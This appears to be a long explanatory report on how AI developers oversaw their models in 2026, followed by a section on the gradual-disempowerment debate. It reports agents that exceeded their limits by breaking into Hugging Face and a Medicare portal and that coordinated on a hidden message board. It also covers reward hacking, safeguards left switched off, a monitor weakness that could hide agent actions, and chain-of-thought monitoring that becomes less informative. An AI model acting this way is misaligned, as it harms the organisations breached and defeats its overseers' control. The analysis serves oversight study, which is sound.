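Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations for several weeks after disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and an error in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company restarted the evaluations with new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to security work.

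Each of these decisions used a formal power, which shows that the power is real, and each had a drawback for the company. But the training pauses and Anthropic's halt all followed incidents, so they are evidence that the companies could react to harm or to an escape. The shelved release is better evidence of prevention, because the tests came before any customer had the model. The tests may not have been the only reason for shelving it, though. By September OpenAI was already under investigation over the summer's events, which gave it commercial and legal reasons to avoid another failure. A full test of prevention would need a case in which staff found a similar problem in a quieter year.

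### Six weeks of warnings

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses, and many were stuck on their tasks and looking for answers elsewhere.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The company had intended to isolate most of the agents from one another and from the internet. On 12 May an agent left a message for others in a shared internal service, which grew into an improvised message board. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board.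 The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the affected service, which accidentally wiped the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. On 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The information existed but had not reached the people who needed it, as at the FAA, where one office knew of the MCAS redesign and two others did not. By contrast, the on-call staff in June had both an alert and the power to stop the run, but they used their judgement and let it continue.

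It is less certain that stopping the June evaluation would have prevented the July attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in tests that restarted after the rebuild, so staff would also have had to find out why the agents were communicating and keep later tests closed until they had fixed the problem. OpenAI concedes only that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

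In June, the evaluation would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Human influence would then lie with whoever sets the shutdown threshold, as it did with whoever set the cut-off score in Allegheny County.

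Most of what outsiders know about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, for an independent analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the observation in May, the alert in June or the discovery on 19 July. The investigators' remit covered how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings.

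### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company closed the weakness, removed the intruder and informed law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

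OpenAI's first effective alert came on 19 July, when its monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI that when the company contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI's monitoring therefore identified the source of an intrusion that Hugging Face's monitoring had already ended. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

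Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. On 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that record what followed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

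| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 19 June |
| Affected organisation notices | 13 to 16 July | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Late September |
| Access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
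| Discovery to notification | 1 day at most | At least 29 days |

The Medicare breach was much smaller. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information, and Australian officials rated the impact as low. But the delay matters more for judging oversight, because nobody else might have found the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. For those 29 days or more, any action by the Australian government depended on a decision by OpenAI.

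Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. That is a reasonable aim for a few days, since a false alarm would waste an agency's time, but it does not explain why OpenAI then used a general inbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's conclusion that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

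The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks about the company's agents' activity on a German website and tried to keep it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

By mid-September OpenAI had adopted deadlines for publishing incidents. A ministerial aide's email in the released Australian documents gives them as six business days for an incident that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit from 12 August, it would have published the Medicare breach by 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that new real-time monitoring had allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, reported by the company itself, but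 it is the kind of change in behaviour that a new procedure should produce.

### How one discovery led to others

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing strongly suggests that the disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. They might have done so eventually.

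This makes disclosure a form of oversight that can change outcomes, even though OpenAI had no authority over Anthropic. It also makes other developers' silence hard to interpret, because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. A report of no incidents after such a search is much better evidence than one from a company that has not searched.

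Outside testers also had incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI describes another case at Irregular, a testing company, where a faulty set-up gave models internet access in tests meant to be isolated.

During the UK institute's testing, a maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code from a model. Code normally enters such a project only if a maintainer accepts it, so the refusal changed the outcome. The maintainer was not supervising the test or following its procedures. One refusal is little evidence of how often maintainers catch malicious code, since those who accept it unknowingly may never find out.

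### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI already protected customers with safeguards that might have prevented the July attack, but it had not extended them to all of its internal tests. Its monitors covered many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. The company later found that adding the missing protections, in the form of the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold.

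A developer that wants to know the worst a model can do has to test it without the filters that would make it refuse, so leaving some safeguards off can be legitimate. This justifies removing limits on what the model will attempt, but it gives no reason to stop monitoring the test from outside.

The test also made trouble more likely. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded some earlier agents for getting results by forbidden means. In one case an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found the original and copied it. The automated grader, itself a form of oversight, gave it a high reward for behaviour that people would have wanted it to reject.

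Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. A commentary on that disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that it lowered its past assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

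A safeguard has no effect when it isn't running, however accurate it is, so for automated checks coverage has to come before accuracy. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the misconduct in the runs it covers, but covers only half of all runs, catches 45 per cent overall if misconduct is spread evenly. It catches less if the unmonitored runs are riskier, as they were at OpenAI.

Monitoring that is meant to cover everything may still miss some actions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified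 the repairs.

Pre-release tests also have limits. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits of new models did not reveal misconduct this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution. These tests should catch the behaviour if it recurs, but, as Hawley found with the Patriot crews, practising on known failures is poor preparation for different ones.

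### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they act. Developers call this text the chain of thought and use other models to scan it for signs of misconduct, because there is too much for people to read. In July, agents often wrote candidly in their chains of thought. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that what the group was doing was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

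OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on the records of the attack and concluded that the system would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because the company had used hindsight to make them better at catching this type of behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they had received an alert and let the run continue.

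OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever the more advanced Astra models use tools for any purpose. But the method works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. According to a September report in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra's chain of thought can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. Outside experts also warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The finding is credible partly because it is awkward for OpenAI, which has made this monitoring a larger part of its defences just as the chain of thought is becoming less informative.

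Monitors may flag fewer runs because a model misbehaves less or because they miss more of its misbehavior. If they flag 50 runs per million for an older model and 10 for a newer one, the newer model may misbehave a fifth as often, or it may misbehave just as often while monitors catch a fifth as much of it. A developer can't tell which is true from the number of alerts alone. It needs cases where it already knows that the model misbehaved, so that it can count how many the monitors flag.

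Monitors can also watch what a model does, which it must reveal in order to affect anything. In its tests during the September pause, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, though harder routes may exist. Watching actions also catches a problem later than detecting the intention behind it would. That delay is harmless for some actions, but others will have done their damage by the time they are logged.

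Reviewers depend on AI because there are too many records for people to read. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day as its AI models helped it review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. METR and Redwood faced the same problem on a smaller scale. They had six days on site, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. People still decided what to look for and what to conclude, but they could not check most of what the agents had read.

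### Supervising research that Claude leads

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

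The figures measure who does the work, not who controls the result. When Claude leads the research, a supervising scientist who chooses the question, understands the experiment and decides whether to believe the answer can still determine the outcome, even if Claude does everything in between. Another supervisor might approve each of Claude's proposals because they look reasonable and nobody has time to repeat the analysis.

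Claude's 80 per cent share of the code is also ambiguous, because the strain on human review depends heavily on whether the total amount of code has grown. If Anthropic's engineers still write as much code as they did when they wrote nearly all of it, the total must have grown about fivefold, and so must the amount to review. If the total has not grown, the engineers write about a fifth of what they used to and have more time to check Claude's code.

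Supervisors' decisions would provide better evidence. Anthropic could count how many Claude-led projects people stopped or redirected, and record why. It could also plant a flawed result among sound ones to see whether the supervisor noticed, or test whether supervisors still understood the work by asking them to predict an experiment's outcome before Claude reported it. Without such tests, a low rate of intervention could be read in the same two ways as a developer's 97 per cent approval of permission prompts.

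The models have also become harder to measure. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction, in the commentator's reading. When tests saturate, the rating depends more on the judgement of staff, who increasingly work with Claude's help.

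### A pledge withdrawn and a dismissal reversed

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

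Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. The argument has some force, since if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, stopping alone gains only a month and loses whatever influence the careful company had. It also fits the proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the leading developers to slow down together. But a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure gives no protection when people would most want it, and competition was already intense when Anthropic made the pledge.

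Anthropic replaced the pledge with published plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and policy. Missing a goal may embarrass the company, which can influence managers, but it does not stop a training run.

It is hard to establish whether the old pledge ever influenced anything. Anthropic never announced a pause under it, but the pledge may still have acted as a deterrent, with staff building safeguards faster because a missing one would have halted their own work. A company can withdraw such a pledge before having to act on it, but it can also stop work without one. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in the summer, months after dropping the pledge, and OpenAI paused training twice.

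Legal power over an AI developer's leaders can prove ineffective, even though it looks stronger than a pledge. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

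The directors had the formal power and used it, but five days later the outcome was nearly the opposite of what they had decided. Their authority depended on employees and investors being willing to work under the decision, and these people could make the company worthless by leaving. A test of whether such power is real should therefore cover both whether it was used and whether the effect lasted. By that standard, OpenAI's September pause was more successful, because training restarted only after repairs.

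The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions in particular. The board publicly complained about Altman's candour and named no model it wanted to stop. Employees might have accepted a narrower decision, such as delaying one release, that didn't threaten the company or their shares. But any board that later considers dismissing its chief executive will know what happened to this board.

### Who could stop a release

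In September Amodei proposed that developers bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI followed with agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

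OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated has this much say over it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of groups and its voluntary decision to invite them, but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

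Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie. An evaluator that hopes for more business has a reason to be lenient, though METR's work alongside Accenture may make leniency easier to spot.

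Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who are afraid will tell evaluators less than the formal terms allow.

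Under these arrangements, evaluators examine and report but have no veto over the company's decisions. They may still have influence, since a public finding that a model is unsafe would make a release harder to defend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little effect on decisions. Comparing what evaluators recommend with what the company then does, particularly when the two disagree, will show how much influence evaluators have.

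The White House accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed on 29 September, encourages the same practice. Signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break its pledge but not the law. The accord also does not change who decides whether to release a system.

A state can make audits compulsory, as Illinois has chosen to do. A developer can then no longer decline an audit or end it when the findings become unwelcome. But the law gives someone outside the company the power to stop a release only if it also requires the auditor's approval first or lets a regulator or court block the release. Otherwise the audit only adds information, and the company still decides whether to release the system.

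Power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which prompted most of these plans, because the model chiefly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst of them to independent investigation. That would help outsiders learn from an attack after it happened, but preventing one would require authority over training runs and internal tests while they are under way. At OpenAI on 27 June, the staff on call had that authority.

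## The argument that humanity could lose influence while its institutions remain

OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation in June. People can also have the power to stop a machine but learn too late that they should have done so. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

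One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that its owner has set to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. The factory owner likewise has the power to stop production but doesn't know in time that he should.

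Later writers extended the worry from one machine to whole economies. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe if the measures leave out what people care about. A police force might reduce reported crime, for instance, without making anyone safer. In the second part of his scenario, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these come to dominate and then break down suddenly. Christiano thought an AI catastrophe would probably look like this rather than begin with a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because they would have no other way to run things and the systems doing nearly all the work could stop them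 from trying.

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later version that he wrote with Stuart Russell. In this scenario, companies automate their management to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies supply one another and no longer have a commercial reason to protect people, while people fail to agree on when to slow the process down or by how much.

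### Six premises

Kulveit and his co-authors turned these scenarios into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. They call such a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument has six steps:

1. These systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
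3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

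None of these steps requires an AI system to rebel or even to want power. The argument depends most on the second and third steps, because they contain the claim that people's usefulness has protected them more than their formal rights have.

### Votes and the need for workers

Explicit control is what people do to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or passing a law. People have implicit control when the system needs them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whether or not they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

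Citizens can lose economic influence while keeping their votes. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a quarter of all workers go on strike. If those workers earn average wages, the government loses 20 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose that taxes on AI companies have replaced most of that income, and taxes on wages supply only 8 per cent of revenue. The same strike then costs the government 2 per cent of its revenue, so it has much less to lose by ignoring the strikers, even though every citizen still has one vote.

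Police and soldiers provide a second form of implicit control, because they can refuse an order and rulers know it. Officials and judges provide a third when they use discretion in applying the law. All of these work partly by deterrence, so the historical record contains few refusals and understates how much soldiers and officials mattered.

The closest real comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states are freer to ignore the public, because untaxed citizens take less part in politics and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to behave similarly.

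The comparison with oil states is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions can receive oil income without losing them. On the other hand, every oil state still needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. A state that also automated those jobs would depend on its citizens less than any existing rentier state does, but no such state has existed.

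### Why nobody would have to plan it

Close human oversight would slow companies down, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those that insist on it to lose business to competitors that don't. AI can also work without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers pay social contributions on human workers and have to follow rules on wages and safety, while few comparable rules apply to AI. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in human training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary. Governments face similar incentives, because they compete with other states and because software does not take bribes or build a rival power base.

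Competition was part of why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development. But weak oversight can also be expensive, as it was for Boeing when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. Competitive pressure to reduce human control is strongest where speed brings immediate profit and the harm from a mistake comes later or falls on someone else.

People could use one system to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the burden onto the state. Citizens who lived on state payments would have lost their economic hold over the government, and the government would have gained one over them. Similarly, a state that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI content gains power over what its citizens believe. Harm can also spread from one system to another, as when the tobacco industry spent decades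 using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

The same links could equally spread good influence, since a responsive state can restrain a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the links are neutral. Mutual reinforcement makes a decline worse if the third premise is right and all three systems come to need people less at about the same time, but it doesn't by itself show that a decline will happen.

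### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on investments or state payments, but decide a shrinking share of what the economy produces | Land, energy and raw materials become too expensive for many people |
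| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins while AI makes most of what people read and watch | Ideas that harm people spread among AI systems and no longer need human believers to survive |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI for advice and drafting | People live under laws they cannot understand, in a state that treats human decisions as a source of error |

As an invented example, suppose people control 90 of the 100 units of spending in an economy, and later control 300 of 10,000. If prices have not changed, they are more than three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 90 per cent to 3 per cent, which is relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of food and land tenfold, the 300 buys only about a third as much of these as the original 90 did, and the disempowerment starts to become absolute.

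Kulveit and colleagues discuss oversight as part of the relative case, in which public services may be better than ever. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Anyone who reviewed an AI system's decisions might need more AI to understand them. "Even if oversight boards and democratic institutions remain in place", these bodies might struggle to control the systems that carry out policy.

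The passage gives no example of a board that has lost control in this way, so it is a forecast. Part of the mechanism has a precedent in the surveillance court, which kept its legal powers but could not use them against the alert list while the NSA's reports were false. The forecast for AI is more pessimistic because it assumes that eventually no one would know enough to notice that a report was wrong.

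### If people own the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied how AI could help small groups seize power, published rough notes criticising the argument, and Kulveit and several co-authors replied. Davidson's first objection is that although AI may end wages, somebody will still own the companies, the computers and the land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have capable AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax that pay heavily.

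Kulveit replied that investors find it hard to keep their share of an economy when it changes radically. The paper's example is England's landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, though Davidson pointed out that this is already true. A co-author answered that workers today can survive losing their savings because they can still earn a wage, whereas people with no wages would be like a pensioner whose pension disappears.

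The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada cannot legally buy shares in the leading private AI companies. Another participant noted that similar restrictions would probably apply to AI systems, so the rules favour rich, well-connected people over everyone else rather than machines over humans.

Davidson suggested that a government could give every citizen a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing a new payment from the state each year. They would still depend on the state to protect the accounts, and a later government could empty them.

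Davidson argued that money also affects culture, because producers have to make what paying customers want. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what customers want in the first place, so whoever produces most of it influences demand as well as supply. Davidson noted that people would still own the AI systems producing it. That is true, but the owners may only want whatever holds attention, in which case nobody is choosing how the culture develops.

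Davidson has the stronger argument on the economic point. Losing wages does not by itself move wealth from people to AI, and the paper says too little about how AI systems would come to own or direct so much of it. But the replies do show that ownership would protect people only as long as the state did, and that it would barely protect those who own little.

### Misaligned AI or a few powerful people

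Davidson's central claim is that each convincing version of the scenario is one of two better-known dangers. Either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't do what people want, or a small group of people ends up with the power that everyone else has lost. He asks how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI is loyal and truthful. It would warn them, they would have every reason to prevent the loss of control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

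Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said his argument holds if an aligned AI system does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He said it fails under a stronger definition, in which AI does what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection, because that definition assumes the problem is already solved. Davidson accepted the distinction but still thought the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger.

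Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about who controls a large organisation. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution itself, and he thinks the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. A chief executive who puts human control ahead of profit may be replaced. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

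A co-author gave a different answer, that leaders could see the danger and accept it. A leader might prefer a hundred years of wealth and power followed by AI control to losing now to a rival who takes the same deal. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Safe AI might also perform worse, and competition would then push companies to use less safe AI even though a safe version exists.

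Davidson tried to build the best case for the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others selling products based on their models. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, companies stop offering truthful AI, and popular beliefs change to justify what everyone is already doing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little evidence there is to constrain them.

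For most people, it makes little difference whether their vote stops mattering because of an AI system or because of a dozen executives, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent it. Antitrust law and limits on executive power are natural remedies if a few people keep control, but restraining those people will not be enough if nobody has control.

### Time to respond

Unlike a coup, which can be over before anyone organises against it, a gradual process gives people years to watch and react. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work can wait until the problem is easier to see and better AI is available to help. If the losses became severe, nearly everybody would have a strong motive to reverse them.

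Kulveit answers that by the time very capable AI exists, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that choose how to build and use it, by taking over some of their work and altering their incentives. A co-author also doubted that leaders would listen to good advice, since leaders today often appoint bad advisers.

A slow process offers more protection if people notice it and can still reverse it. Absolute disempowerment would be hard to miss, but relative disempowerment could come with rising incomes and normal elections, so people might see no reason to respond. The loss of expertise also makes waiting risky. If a tax office has used AI for 20 years and nobody remembers how to assess a return without it, voters who decide to restore human control may find no one who can exercise it.

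### When the machine is the better judge

Davidson also objects to the paper's assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, ignorant and short-sighted, and that refusing to let an AI system govern could be a grave mistake if it were well aligned and more capable than any minister. He would want everyone to have an AI system that represented their own political interests.

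Kulveit asked whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state in general, human officials would only approve its conclusions. If it served one person, such as the president, that person would become something close to a dictator, and both citizens and other parts of the state would resist. Wiener described a related difficulty in 1960. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but a clever Greek slave must often have directed his less intelligent Roman master.

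Davidson is right that delegation differs from loss of influence. A client who always follows her lawyer's advice still has influence if she chose the lawyer, can judge the results and can hire another one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about whole societies. Delegation alone does not show permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other options and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to explain separately how authority moves to AI, how people's ability to act declines and why they cannot get it back.

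Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that speak for people's interests, so the two sides are closer here than they first appear. The remaining dispute is whether people could keep the power to replace a delegate that understands politics far better than they do.

### What happened to the king

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in those duties and could use the money. The authority still carries his title, but he now has hardly any say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

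Royal assent is an even clearer case. A bill passed by Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents, but no monarch has refused since 1708, when Queen Anne withheld assent from a bill on the Scottish militia on her ministers' advice. A machine that assented to every bill would have produced the same laws since then. The procedure has survived without giving the monarch control over legislation, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that human institutions in general could survive without giving people control.

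The way monarchs lost power fits the argument less well. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688 after another conflict with Parliament, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. These kings knew what they were losing and fought to keep it. Their history looks more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues set aside than a slow drift. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted.

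Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to agree that ordinary people should have more power. This is closer to the paper's account of culture, in which people read mostly what AI writes and gradually accept its arguments. But the writers may have persuaded their readers because they were right. The power that kings lost also went to other people, most of whom were better off for it, whereas if humanity as a whole lost power to AI, no wider public would inherit it.

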